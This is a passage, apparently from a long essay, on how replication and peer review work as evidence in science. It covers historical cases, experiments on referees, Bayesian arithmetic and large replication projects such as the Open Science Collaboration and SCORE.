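Norton's third case is a failed replication that physicists did not accept as a refutation. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the "ether wind" that the Earth should feel if light travels through a medium filling space, and found none. Dayton Miller, president of the American Physical Society, repeated the experiment on Mount Wilson in California with a very sensitive apparatus. In 1925 he announced a wind of 10 kilometres a second, which, if correct, meant that relativity was wrong. Einstein suspected that temperature was responsible, and noted that a difference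 of a tenth of a degree in the air along the light's path would be enough to produce Miller's result. Hans Thirring pointed out that a wind from a fixed direction in space should seem to change compass direction as the Earth turns, while about 95% of Miller's readings pointed north-west. In 1955 Robert Shankland and colleagues reanalysed Miller's data and found that his positive results were linked to temperature changes in the apparatus.

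In the last case, a replication succeeded but convinced few scientists. Controlled trials in 1988 and 1999 found that heart patients did better when strangers prayed for them. Critics, including some religious ones, replied that there was no reason to expect a deity to act through recovery statistics, so the trials could not be evidence of one. In 2001 Leonard Leibovici published a trial in which people prayed in 2000 for patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. The prayed-for patients had gone home sooner. He later explained that he had meant to ask whether anyone would believe a correctly conducted study of something impossible.

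Norton says a formal account cannot explain why such a trial counts for nothing. That seems too strong, because Bayes's rule explains it easily. A trial that would succeed by luck one time in twenty can multiply the odds of a claim by at most twenty. If someone starts with odds of one in a billion that prayer works backwards in time, a success raises them to one in fifty million, and a second success to one in 2.5 million. But the rule only combines these numbers. The twenty and the billion come from what people know about chance, medicine and time, which is Norton's point.

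The 2025 manuscript *Replication is an epistemic principle in material theory of induction* defends replication within Norton's own theory. It accepts that replication is not a rule of logic, but argues that it is how scientists find out which background facts to trust. One of its examples is the diabetes drug metformin, which European doctors began using in 1958 and continued to use for decades without understanding how it worked, because it kept lowering blood sugar. This objection to Norton is weaker than it looks, because he requires only some possibility that the treatment causes the effect, and a swallowed drug easily meets that requirement.

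The manuscript also credits replication with explaining Miller's result, but Shankland's team re-analysed old records and did not repeat the experiment. The manuscript's general point still seems right. The belief that bacteria cannot live in the stomach was itself a background fact, and repeated findings of bacteria there overturned it.

### What counts as the same experiment

Psychologists call a replication "direct" if it copies the original experiment as closely as possible, and "conceptual" if it tests the same idea in another way. In *Why Replication Is Overrated*, Feest (2019) argues that both achieve less than people hope.

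Suppose researchers play children a fast piece by Mozart in a major key, and the children then do better on an intelligence test. If a hundred laboratories play the same recording and get the same improvement, they will have ruled out luck. They still won't know whether Mozart, the speed or the key was responsible, or whether the test measured intelligence. In Feest's words, direct replication may provide evidence "for the existence of something, but it cannot say existence of what".

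A conceptual replication would use a different piece by Mozart or a different test. But treating another of his pieces as "the same thing" assumes that Mozart is what matters, which is the open question. Feest prefers to call this kind of work exploration.

In 1993 Frances Rauscher and two colleagues reported the Mozart effect, an improvement in people's performance on spatial tests after listening to Mozart. Several groups failed to repeat the result, and much of the argument that followed was about which music and which tests to use. In 2001 William Thompson, Glenn Schellenberg and Gabriela Husain compared a lively Mozart sonata with a slow, sad piece by Albinoni. People did better on a spatial test only after the Mozart, and the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how alert and cheerful the listeners were.

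Feest's argument works well against treating a successful replication as proof of an explanation. It is less convincing as a reason to do fewer direct replications, since there is no point in asking what kind of effect something is if the first result was luck. Hudson (2021), in *Explicating Exact versus Conceptual Replication*, argues that replication matters even when researchers are looking for systematic error. The result of a comparison between Mozart and Albinoni can also be a fluke, and researchers need to repeat the comparison to find out.

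In *What Is a Replication?* (2020), the philosopher Edouard Machery tries to get rid of the distinction between direct and conceptual replication. He compares replicating an experiment to drawing a new sample. In an experiment on listening to a Mozart sonata, for example, the parts include the participants, the music and the test. The experimenter treats some parts as fixed and others as samples from a larger group, and a replication draws those samples afresh. If the claim is about that one sonata, a replication needs new listeners and the same sonata. If it is about Mozart's music in general, the sonata was also a sample, so a study with another sonata is just as much a replication. Changing a fixed part makes a new experiment that extends the first. Machery thinks the only purpose of a replication is to find out whether the original experiment was reliable, meaning roughly that it would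 give the same result with a fresh sample.

This approach is useful because it makes researchers say how general their claim is before anyone tries to repeat the experiment. In *Replications in Comparative Psychology*, Halina (2021) applied the approach to studies of whether apes and monkeys understand what others are thinking, and found that genuine replications are common among them.

Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, argues that there are deep reasons to keep the old distinction. According to Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, Machery misunderstands how random sampling relates to generalising. This is a real weakness in practice, since psychologists rarely pick their participants at random, and they pick stimuli such as sonatas at random even less often. Fletcher and his colleagues also think Machery overlooks that psychologists are partly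 arguing about how to divide limited time and money between checking old findings and extending them.

### Research that nobody can repeat

All these arguments concern experiments that someone could in principle repeat. Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher of biology, argued in *Rethinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality* (2018) that researchers' control over conditions varies greatly, and that no single standard fits all research. A clinical trial follows a fixed procedure that another hospital can repeat. An archaeologist destroys a site by digging it up. An anthropologist who lives in a village for a year learns things that depend on who she is and whom she befriends, so a second anthropologist may give a different account even if the first was careful. Leonelli thinks such researchers should explain the circumstances of their work and preserve their records and materials.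 Others could then check the work by examining those records and materials instead of repeating it.

Stephan Guttinger, in *The limits of replicability* (2020), grouped her with several other philosophers as "new localists", who deny that replicability is a standard for all of science. He also identified their main problem, which is that they have to say which fields the standard covers, or anyone with a doubtful result can claim an exemption. One answer is to decide whether the standard applies by looking at the claim rather than the field. An archaeologist's report that a grave held a sword is about one grave, and the sword, the photographs and the notes have to support it. If the archaeologist also claims that warriors in that region were usually buried with swords, researchers can test that claim by examining other graves.

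Even when an experiment can be repeated exactly, the result may be uninformative. Cells and animals respond to their surroundings, so two laboratories can follow the same instructions and see different things without either making a mistake. The 2025 manuscript describes this happening with a strain of mice carrying the C9orf72 gene. When laboratories could not agree on the animals' traits, they had to compare their conditions to find out why. A count of successes and failures would have explained little.

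Biologists also do a good deal of replication without calling it that. The first figure of a new paper often repeats an earlier finding, and many experiments include a "positive control", a part that should give a known result if everything is working. Guttinger has called these checks "microreplications". They are quick and useful, but a laboratory that can't get a control to work may drop the project, and nobody else hears of the failure.

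### Why a different method can be better than a copy

Hudson mentions a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm that other laboratories successfully repeated for decades. Brehm asked people to rate some household goods, let them choose between two of the items, and then asked for new ratings. People usually rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists concluded that people change their preferences to justify their choices.

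In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the ratings would move apart even if choosing changed nothing. A rating is an imprecise measure of how much someone likes a thing. When two items have the same rating, a person will usually choose the one she already liked slightly more, and her second rating is likely to reflect that. Chen and Risen had some people give both sets of ratings before choosing, and the ratings still moved apart. Later experiments that avoided the flaw found a real but smaller effect. Faithful copies of Brehm's design could not expose the flaw because they all included it.

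A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a probability f that a method has a hidden flaw that always makes a false claim look true. Without the flaw, a false claim passes by luck with probability a, and a true claim always passes. Then n successes with the same method multiply the odds of the claim by

1 / (f + (1 − f)aⁿ)

Let f be one in ten and a be one in twenty. One success then multiplies the odds by 6.9. A successful copy raises this factor to only 9.8, and no number of copies can raise it past 10, just as a shared fault limited what Sprat's hundred witnesses could add. If the second success instead comes from a different method, whose flaws are unrelated to the first's, the factor rises to about 48. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 10 would be at 41% after one success, 49% after a successful copy, and 83% if the second success came from the different method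 instead.

The best-known case of varied methods agreeing is Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a mole of any substance (about two grams of hydrogen, for instance). Around 1908 the French physicist Jean Perrin counted tiny grains of resin floating in water. The grains thin out with height, as air does on a mountain. If n₀ is the number at the bottom, the number at height h should be

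n = n₀ exp(−Nmgh / RT)

where m is the mass of a grain less the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. Perrin could measure everything except N, so his counts gave him N, which he put at about 6.8 × 10²³. Others had obtained values from the blue of the sky, which depends on how many molecules scatter the sunlight. Radium gave another. Physicists counted the particles it shot out, measured the helium that the particles turned into, and divided.

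In *Les Atomes* (1913), Perrin listed about a dozen values for Avogadro's number, all between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. A mistake in counting resin grains would not affect a value calculated from the colour of the sky. If molecules did not exist, it would be a remarkable coincidence for such different methods to agree even this well. Repeating the resin experiment a dozen times would have been much less convincing. But the agreement supports the existence of molecules better than it supports any particular figure. The modern value is 6.022 × 10²³, and Perrin's own was about 13% too high.

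### When varied evidence fails

Checking a result by different methods helps only if they don't share a fault, and a shared fault can be hard to notice. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops in air, and his result gave a value for Avogadro's number of about 6.06 × 10²³. This was slightly too high because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air, and anyone who repeated the experiment with that figure would have made the same error. X-ray studies of crystals looked like an independent check, but for years physicists calculated the spacing of atoms in their crystals from Millikan's result, so the two methods were bound to agree. The X-ray value came out different only around 1930, after physicists had learned to measure X-ray wavelengths with ruled gratings. New measurements of the viscosity of air then showed that Millikan's figure had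 caused the error.

Separate experiments can also share a fault in the researchers' habits. If two psychologists use quite different tests but each tries several analyses and reports only the one that worked, their agreement is weak evidence. The same is true when one researcher tries ten methods and publishes only the two that agree.

The methods also have to test the same claim. Hudson discusses experiments on "priming", the idea that a brief cue can change behaviour without people noticing. In one, subliminal pictures of black men's faces were supposed to make people react more aggressively, and in another, words associated with old age were supposed to make them walk more slowly. Hudson counts the second as a conceptual replication of the first because both test priming, and he thinks science needs such links to build general theories. Even if it does, success with the words would be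 very weak evidence that the pictures had any effect. Perrin's methods all had to produce the same number, and most could easily have produced a different one, whereas almost any change in behaviour can count as agreement with "priming".

Repeating an experiment with the same method is sometimes more informative than using a second method, even a fully independent one, as Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). Suppose a new kind of detector has only a one in five chance of working. If it works, it is always right, and if it doesn't, it gives a positive reading at random one time in ten. One positive reading multiplies the odds of the claim by 3.5. A second from a different detector with the same chance of working brings the total to about 12. A second from the same detector brings it to 26, because a broken detector would rarely give two positive readings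 in a row, so the repetition is good evidence that the detector works. The flaw in Brehm's design, by contrast, produced the expected result nearly every time. Whether to repeat a method or change it depends on which kind of fault is more likely.

### In defence of copying

The strongest reason to repeat an experiment closely is that a failure then casts some doubt on the original result. A conceptual replication uses a very different experiment, so if it fails, the original researcher can say that it tested something else, and often nobody will disagree. Harold Pashler and Christine Harris made this argument in 2012. They added that a failed conceptual replication is unlikely to reach a journal, while a successful one will be published as support. A field that relies on conceptual replications could therefore publish many successes for an effect that does not exist.

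Replication can also control for fraud, as well as for chance and faults in the original set-up. These are among the functions listed by the psychologist Stefan Schmidt, whose list is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results*. There is no reason to expect a fabricated result to recur in someone else's laboratory, so it matters who repeats the experiment. Some psychologists want exact replications done in the original laboratory, so that a failure can't be blamed on a change of setting. Daniel Simons wants other laboratories to do them, in case the result depended on something peculiar to the first. His approach is better for detecting fraud or a local fault.

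Even psychologists who prefer conceptual replication generally accept that repeating the original experiment is the right test when the claim is about a particular treatment. A hospital deciding whether to use a drug at a certain dose needs to know whether that drug will work again at that dose, and a study of a related drug is a poor substitute.

Recent work has turned to which results are worth replicating. In *The value of replications goes beyond replicability*, Feldman comments on a formula that Peder Isager and colleagues proposed in 2025 for measuring the value of a replication. Feldman wants far more direct replications, by independent researchers who register their plans in advance and use large enough samples. He ties the value of each replication to the value of the research it repeats, and says replicators often find errors, improve measurements and clarify the theory in the process.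 Some of that is the exploration Feest wants, and a researcher who has to rebuild someone else's experiment in detail is well placed to notice what its author took for granted.

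## Experiments on peer review itself, 1982–2026

Scientists repeat few experiments, so most readers of a paper depend on the checking done before publication, which at most journals now means refereeing. Since 1982 researchers have tested referees much as Robert Wood tested Blondlot, by changing something, often in secret, and seeing whether the referees noticed.

### How many errors referees find

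In 1998 Godlee et al. took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses to it, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Some reviewers could see the authors' names and others could not, some had to sign their reports, and one group did not know it was in an experiment. No group mentioned significantly more weaknesses than another.

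In a larger trial with similar results, Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, 2008). Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Of the nine major errors, reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers received training after the first paper, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but it helped only slightly. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of such training and also concluded that it may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

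A reviewer who has found one fatal error has little reason to list eight more, which may explain some of the low counts. It can't explain most of them, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. One of the planted errors was biased randomisation, which means that patients were assigned to treatments in a way that can invalidate the comparison. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed this error, but fewer than 40% of the others did.

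Journals usually ask more than one referee, which helps them catch more errors. If three referees worked independently and each had a 29% chance of spotting any given error, as in the first *BMJ* paper, together they would find between five and six of the nine on average. The real figure would be lower, because some errors are easier to see than others and the referees would tend to find the same ones.

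Referees also overlook missing information. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compared two ways of checking 119 reports of medical trials for nine possible faults, such as incomplete reporting or a change in the main outcome. The usual review process got an average of 5.03 of the nine right, compared with the 4.5 expected from coin tosses. Junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial, but had some online training and a checklist, averaged 6.39. Ordinary referees may not have realized that they were expected to look for missing details, which a checklist makes explicit.

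### What nobody asks referees to do

All the planted errors were visible in the text. Referees do not normally rerun the experiment or inspect the apparatus, and they often do not see the raw data, so they usually cannot detect errors that the text does not reveal.

Heesen and Bright's *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021) collects evidence on fraud. Several well-known frauds passed review, and later inquiries found no reason to think the referees or editors had been especially careless. Referees who suspect fraud also say they are reluctant to allege it. The criminologist Ben-Yehuda, whom Heesen and Bright quote, reported that referees had detected almost no frauds because "reading a paper is neither a replication nor a lie-detecting device".

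### One paper, two verdicts

Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, tested whether referees agree on which papers are good by resubmitting twelve articles to the psychology journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. The articles came from prestigious American departments, but Peters and Ceci replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article, which left nine articles to go through review. The journals rejected eight of them, and many of the referees complained of "serious methodological flaws".

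Peters and Ceci did not also resubmit the articles under their original names for comparison, so the rejections alone don't show that the referees looked down on unknown institutions. The journals rejected about 80% of everything they received. At that rate, they would have rejected at least eight of any nine papers about 44% of the time, whatever names were on them.

The experiment is better evidence that referees are inconsistent. The journals had accepted all nine articles before, so consistent referees should have accepted most of them again. Some findings may have seemed dated by then, but that would not make their methods flawed. Nine articles are too few to measure how inconsistent referees are.

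Much better figures come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference whose papers count for about as much as journal articles do in other fields. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, gave about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the results and what became of the papers. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on that experiment.

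| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Two committees that each accept a fraction p of papers at random will disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them. In 2021 p was 0.227, which gives the 35.1% in the table. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but a second committee would still have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The disagreement rate measured in 2021 is slightly too low, because the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on about 27%.

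Few of these disagreements seem to have been about plain mistakes. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. Of the 203 papers on which the committees disagreed in 2021, the conference rejected only four for this reason, and the committees disagreed on whether two more had a fatal flaw. Most of the other disagreements were presumably about how interesting or important the work was. In a separate survey that year, pairs of co-authors also disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

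The committees agreed least about the best papers. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. That overlap is hardly better than chance, so a conference that accepted only its favourites would be more arbitrary.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a score is personal opinion. They treated the score that referee j gives paper i as a sum of three parts:

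score = fᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here f is the quality all referees would agree on, b is how generous this referee is in general, and e is this referee's own view of this paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After the chairs corrected for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other referees did not share.

The model predicts a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or about 0.50, between two referees' corrected scores. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 they observed between the two committees. But the observed correlation is between averages of three or more scores, and averaging should cancel out some of the personal opinion. For averages of three, the model predicts about 0.75. So the committees agreed less than the model predicts, perhaps because referees on the same committee discussed the papers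 and influenced one another.

Agreement between referees does not show that they are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by counting the references in each paper. They therefore looked at how many citations the papers had received after seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, the scores had essentially no relation to citations (a correlation of 0.05). Among 680 rejected papers that had come out elsewhere, those with higher scores got more citations. They concluded that reviewing had been good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

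That seems fair, with two reservations. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and any correlation is harder to detect in a narrow range. People also cite papers for being useful, fashionable or wrong.

### Whose name is on the paper

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of an author's reputation in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper that two of them had written. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at Chapman University in California, so a difference in affiliation could not influence the result. A journal editor sent out 3,299 invitations to review the paper and received 534 reports.

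The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reviewers who agreed to review before seeing any author's name. Each then received a version of the manuscript that named only Smith, only Inoua, or neither.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also thought the paper's data better supported its conclusions, although the text was identical. The experiment used only one paper at one journal, and the reviewers knew their reports would be part of some study. But the gap is very large, and chance does not plausibly explain it.

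When the invitation itself named the author, people were more willing to review for Smith. Those who agreed to review for Inoua were milder than reviewers who had agreed without seeing a name. This offset part of Inoua's disadvantage compared with fully anonymous review, and the rest was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained.

A layman who can't follow a paper has good reason to consider the author's record, as Hardwig argued, but a referee is supposed to add a judgement of the paper itself. If Smith's name shapes that judgement, a reader who trusts the paper both because Smith wrote it and because referees approved it is partly counting Smith's reputation twice.

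In the 1998 trial by Godlee et al., reviewers who could not see the authors' names were less likely to recommend rejection, but they found no more errors than reviewers who could. Hiding names may make reviewers fairer.

The effect may also keep newcomers out. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences. Newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of its papers if its referees could see authors' names, even after allowing for the conference's size, age and reputation. The conferences chose their own rules, so some other difference between them could be responsible.

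### Should journals stop reviewing before publication?

The philosophers Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright think this evidence reflects badly enough on review before publication to justify abolishing it. Under their proposal, authors would post a paper on a public archive when they thought it was ready, and could revise it in response to comments. Journals would then select from the archived papers, using referees if they wished. Parts of mathematics and physics already work much like this.

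Heesen and Bright judge the change only by whether science would produce more knowledge in less time. They argue that each likely effect either favours abolition or makes no clear difference, so there is no need to weigh the effects against one another. Results would come out sooner, and researchers could choose how much time to spend reviewing. Careers would depend less on the opinions of an editor and up to three referees, and more on how the whole field came to regard the work. Libraries would save money, since an archive costs perhaps $10 per article to maintain, against a 2008 estimate of about £4,000 to publish and distribute a journal article. They admit that open-access journals could bring much of this saving without abolition.

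Defenders of review usually argue first that it filters out bad work. Heesen and Bright answer that almost anything can get published somewhere, so passing review reveals little. They add that referees' verdicts should correlate if referees can recognise merit, and that studies generally find they do not. That claim is too strong for machine learning, where the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014 and nearly 0.59 in 2021. Referees there recognise some merit, and the citation figures suggest they are best at identifying weak papers. But filtering after publication could catch the same papers. The case for filtering before publication is strongest where people may act on a bad result before anyone has reviewed it, as with a medical treatment.

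Review can also improve papers. Researchers who compared the submitted and final versions of 93 medical trial reports found relatively few changes, but most of the changes referees had requested were improvements, such as added details of randomisation and blinding. Heesen and Bright agree that feedback is valuable and expect colleagues to go on giving it. But if publication no longer depended on review, authors would be free to ignore that feedback, and an author whose trial had an embarrassing weakness would have less reason to describe it.

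They are less sure about unknown authors, who can now win attention by getting into a prestigious journal. If everyone published on an archive, readers might simply choose names they knew. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, in which recognition tends to go to people who already have it. Heesen and Bright reply that review before publication may favour famous authors just as much, and that nobody has compared the two. The results for Smith and Inoua support both sides, showing how badly a novice can do when referees see his name and how much anonymity helps him. But anonymity is hard to combine with an archive. Huber and colleagues kept their paper off the internet until they had collected all the reports, because otherwise a reviewer could have identified the authors by searching for the title.

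Journalists and officials also use "peer reviewed" as a sign that a claim deserves to be taken seriously. Heesen and Bright accept that outsiders need a sign like this, but think the present one encourages overconfidence. A better sign could be that a journal selected the paper months or years after publication, once more people had responded to it, though outsiders would have no sign until then.

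*Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, a reply to critics of review before publication, objects that they ignore the cost of changing systems and some ways such review may prevent bias. Elton, in *A Defense of Peer Review*, accepts that a good deal of junk appears in top journals but would strengthen review instead of replacing it.

The argument for abolition is weakest in its treatment of unmeasured effects. Heesen and Bright count a factor as neutral when there is too little evidence to say whether it favors peer review or abolition. They acknowledge the uncertainty this leaves, but an unmeasured effect could still be large. If famous names came to dominate the archives, or officials acted on worthless papers, the harm could outweigh the time saved. The evidence gives more support to trying abolition in more fields and measuring the results than to adopting it everywhere.

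### Papers and reviews written by machines

None of these experiments used papers or reviews written by language models, which can now produce both. Writing a believable account of an experiment that never happened used to require time and knowledge of the field, and language models reduce the need for both. Good prose and a well-organised argument are therefore now weaker evidence that someone did the work.

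Software that detects machine-written text is useful only if its false flags are few compared with the number of machine-written reviews. Suppose a conference the size of NeurIPS in 2021 receives 27,000 reviews, and a detector catches 90% of the machine-written ones but wrongly flags 1% of the others. If machines wrote 10% of the reviews, the detector flags about 2,430 correctly and 243 wrongly. If they wrote 1%, it flags 243 correctly and 267 wrongly, so more than half of the flags are wrong. Even a correct flag doesn't show whether what the review says is true.

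A machine could also act as a referee. Three reports from one language model would be much less useful than three from independent experts, because the model may miss the same error each time. It could also do extremely well in an experiment like the one at NeurIPS by giving the same verdict on every copy of a paper, as Cortes and Lawrence noted of counting references. Planted errors would be a better test, especially new ones that could not have been in the model's training data, with some sound papers included to measure its false alarm rate.

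### What "peer reviewed" entitles a reader to infer

When a paper is peer reviewed, readers can normally infer that an editor and a few people with relevant knowledge read it and found no reason to reject it, but not that they checked the data or that other referees would have agreed. One committee's decision does help predict another's. At NeurIPS in 2021, one committee was about 3.3 times as likely to accept a paper the other had accepted as one the other had rejected. But no experiment described here measured how much more often referees accept true findings than false ones.

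Acceptance is also weaker evidence that a paper is sound when its author could try several journals. Suppose a journal accepts 30% of sound papers and 10% of seriously flawed ones, so that acceptance triples the odds that a paper is sound. If authors can try up to five such journals, and each decides independently, 83% of sound papers and 41% of flawed ones will eventually be accepted. Knowing only that one of the journals accepted a paper then about doubles the odds that it is sound. With ten journals, it raises them by only about half.

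## Large replication projects, 2005–2026

Nearly every finding tested in large replication projects had already passed peer review, so the projects give some idea of how often refereed results can be replicated. The experiments on referees could not measure this. A decade before the first large project reported its results, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued from a calculation alone that most published findings are false.

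### Why a significant result can be false

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. They write this threshold as α. A study's power is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is an effect of a stated size. Power equals 1 − β, where β is the probability of missing the effect.

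Neither number is the probability that a significant finding is true, because that also depends on how many of the hypotheses being tested were true to begin with. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, called the ratio of true to false hypotheses in a field R. The share of significant findings that are true is then

(1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

Suppose researchers test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so that R is 1 to 10. With power of 0.8, they detect 80 of the true ones. With a threshold of 0.05, they also get significant results for 50 of the 1,000 false ones. Of the 130 significant findings, 80 are therefore true, or 62%. If independent teams repeat all 130 studies with the same power and threshold, they will get significant results again for 64 of the true findings and two or three of the false ones. About 96% of the findings that are significant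 both times are true.

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out that the formula is simpler when written in odds. A significant result multiplies the prior odds by its Bayes factor, (1 − β)/α, which is 16 here. A failed replication with the same power multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. A finding with odds of 1.6 to 1 would still have a 25% chance of being true after one such failure.

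These figures hold only if the studies are unbiased and their errors are independent. Ioannidis used u for the proportion of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as positive, for instance because they tried several ways of excluding patients. If u is 10%, the 62% in the example falls to 36%, and if u is 30% it falls to 20%. Competition between teams also lowers the probability that a reported effect is real. If ten unbiased teams test the same hypothesis and readers hear only that at least one found an effect, that probability is again about 20%.

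Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, cite an earlier survey of 600 reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect but called Ioannidis's proof partly circular. They said his model severely limits how much evidence any study can provide. They have a point, because in the model a bias of u keeps a study's Bayes factor below 1/u, however large the study is. With u at 30%, no study could multiply the odds that a claim is true by more than about 3.3. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his own examples ranged from a 0.1% to an 85% chance of being true. He added that even without bias, findings from most studies that are neither large nor randomised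 would probably be false.

The claim that most published findings are false depends on the values of R and u, which nobody had measured. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that critics found the assumptions pessimistic. The model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, which fits badly where many effects are real but tiny. Repeating a large batch of studies cannot measure R or u directly, but it shows how often published findings recur.

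### Psychology and the social sciences

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published replications of 100 studies that had appeared in three leading psychology journals in 2008. The replicators used the original materials where they could and asked the original authors to comment on their plans. Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported a significant effect, and 36% of those replications found a significant effect in the same direction. The effects in the replications were on average about half as large as the original effects.

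Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social-science experiments that *Nature* and *Science* had published between 2010 and 2015. They expected the published effects to be too large, so if a first attempt failed, they recruited more people until they had 90% power to detect an effect half the original size. Their samples averaged about five times the size of the originals. Thirteen of the 21 experiments (62%) succeeded, and the effects were again about half the original size on average. Other researchers who bet on the results beforehand expected 63% to succeed and were mostly right about which ones, so experts could often identify doubtful findings when asked to.

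The largest test so far comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. With each paper weighted equally, 49% of the findings were significant again in the same direction, about 40% showed no significant effect, and the remaining 10% were significant in the opposite direction. Success rates for the six disciplines ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the sample included only 13 education papers and the differences could easily be due to chance.

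SCORE began with a random sample of papers, but teams completed replications only where they had the money, skills and interest. Nobody knows whether the studies that were too expensive to repeat would have replicated more or less often.

Even a perfectly accurate replication success rate would differ from the share of findings that are true. In the earlier example, 62% of significant findings are true, but replications with power of 0.8 would miss a fifth of those true effects and so succeed only about half the time.

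### Cancer experiments and Brazilian laboratories

The drug companies Bayer and Amgen reported that they could confirm only 25% and 11%, respectively, of the promising findings they had tried to repeat, but they released little information about the failed studies. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology aimed to do the same work publicly. It planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published from 2010 to 2012, and finished 50 from 23 papers.

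Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, describe the obstacles to repeating the 193 experiments. Public data were available for only four experiments, and for 68% of the 193 the team got no data even after asking. No paper described an experiment in enough detail for someone else to design a replication. Some left out how many cells were injected into each mouse or on which days measurements were taken. The original authors were very helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help or did not answer. Once laboratory work began, 67% of the protocols needed changes, and the team could make only 41% of those changes.

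A modern methods section is supposed to let another expert repeat the work, but none in this sample was enough on its own. Boyle's readers had the same trouble with his air pump.

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of the 50 completed experiments. Where the original paper had reported a positive effect as a number, 43% of replications were significant in the same direction, compared with about 87% expected if the original results had been accurate. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the originals. Findings of no effect replicated more often, with 12 of 15 holding up on most of the criteria. The true success rate for the 53 papers may be even lower if authors with sound results were more willing to help with the replications.

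How much a low replication rate matters depends on what the experiments are for. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine that selects treatments for trials in patients. They accept that many of the findings it selects don't replicate, but point out that nobody knows how often its rejections are correct. A stricter machine would send fewer useless drugs to trial but might also reject some good ones.

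*Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026) reports 143 replications of 56 experiments, carried out by 56 laboratories. The experiments used three common methods: a test of living cells in a dish, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. Each laboratory received the published method and had to fill in any missing details without seeing the original paper or its result. A committee that did not know the outcomes then excluded 53 of the replications, mostly because they departed from the plan or were poorly designed.

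Of the 45 experiments left, between 20% and 44% replicated, depending on the criterion. The median difference between the compared groups was 80% in the original papers and 8% in the replications. Measurements varied more than the planners expected, so some replications had too little statistical power. Low power explains only a small part of the result, because 26% of the 35 experiments with adequate power came out significant, compared with 20% of all 45.

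| Project | Findings repeated | Significant again in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration, 2015 | 97 in psychology | 36% |
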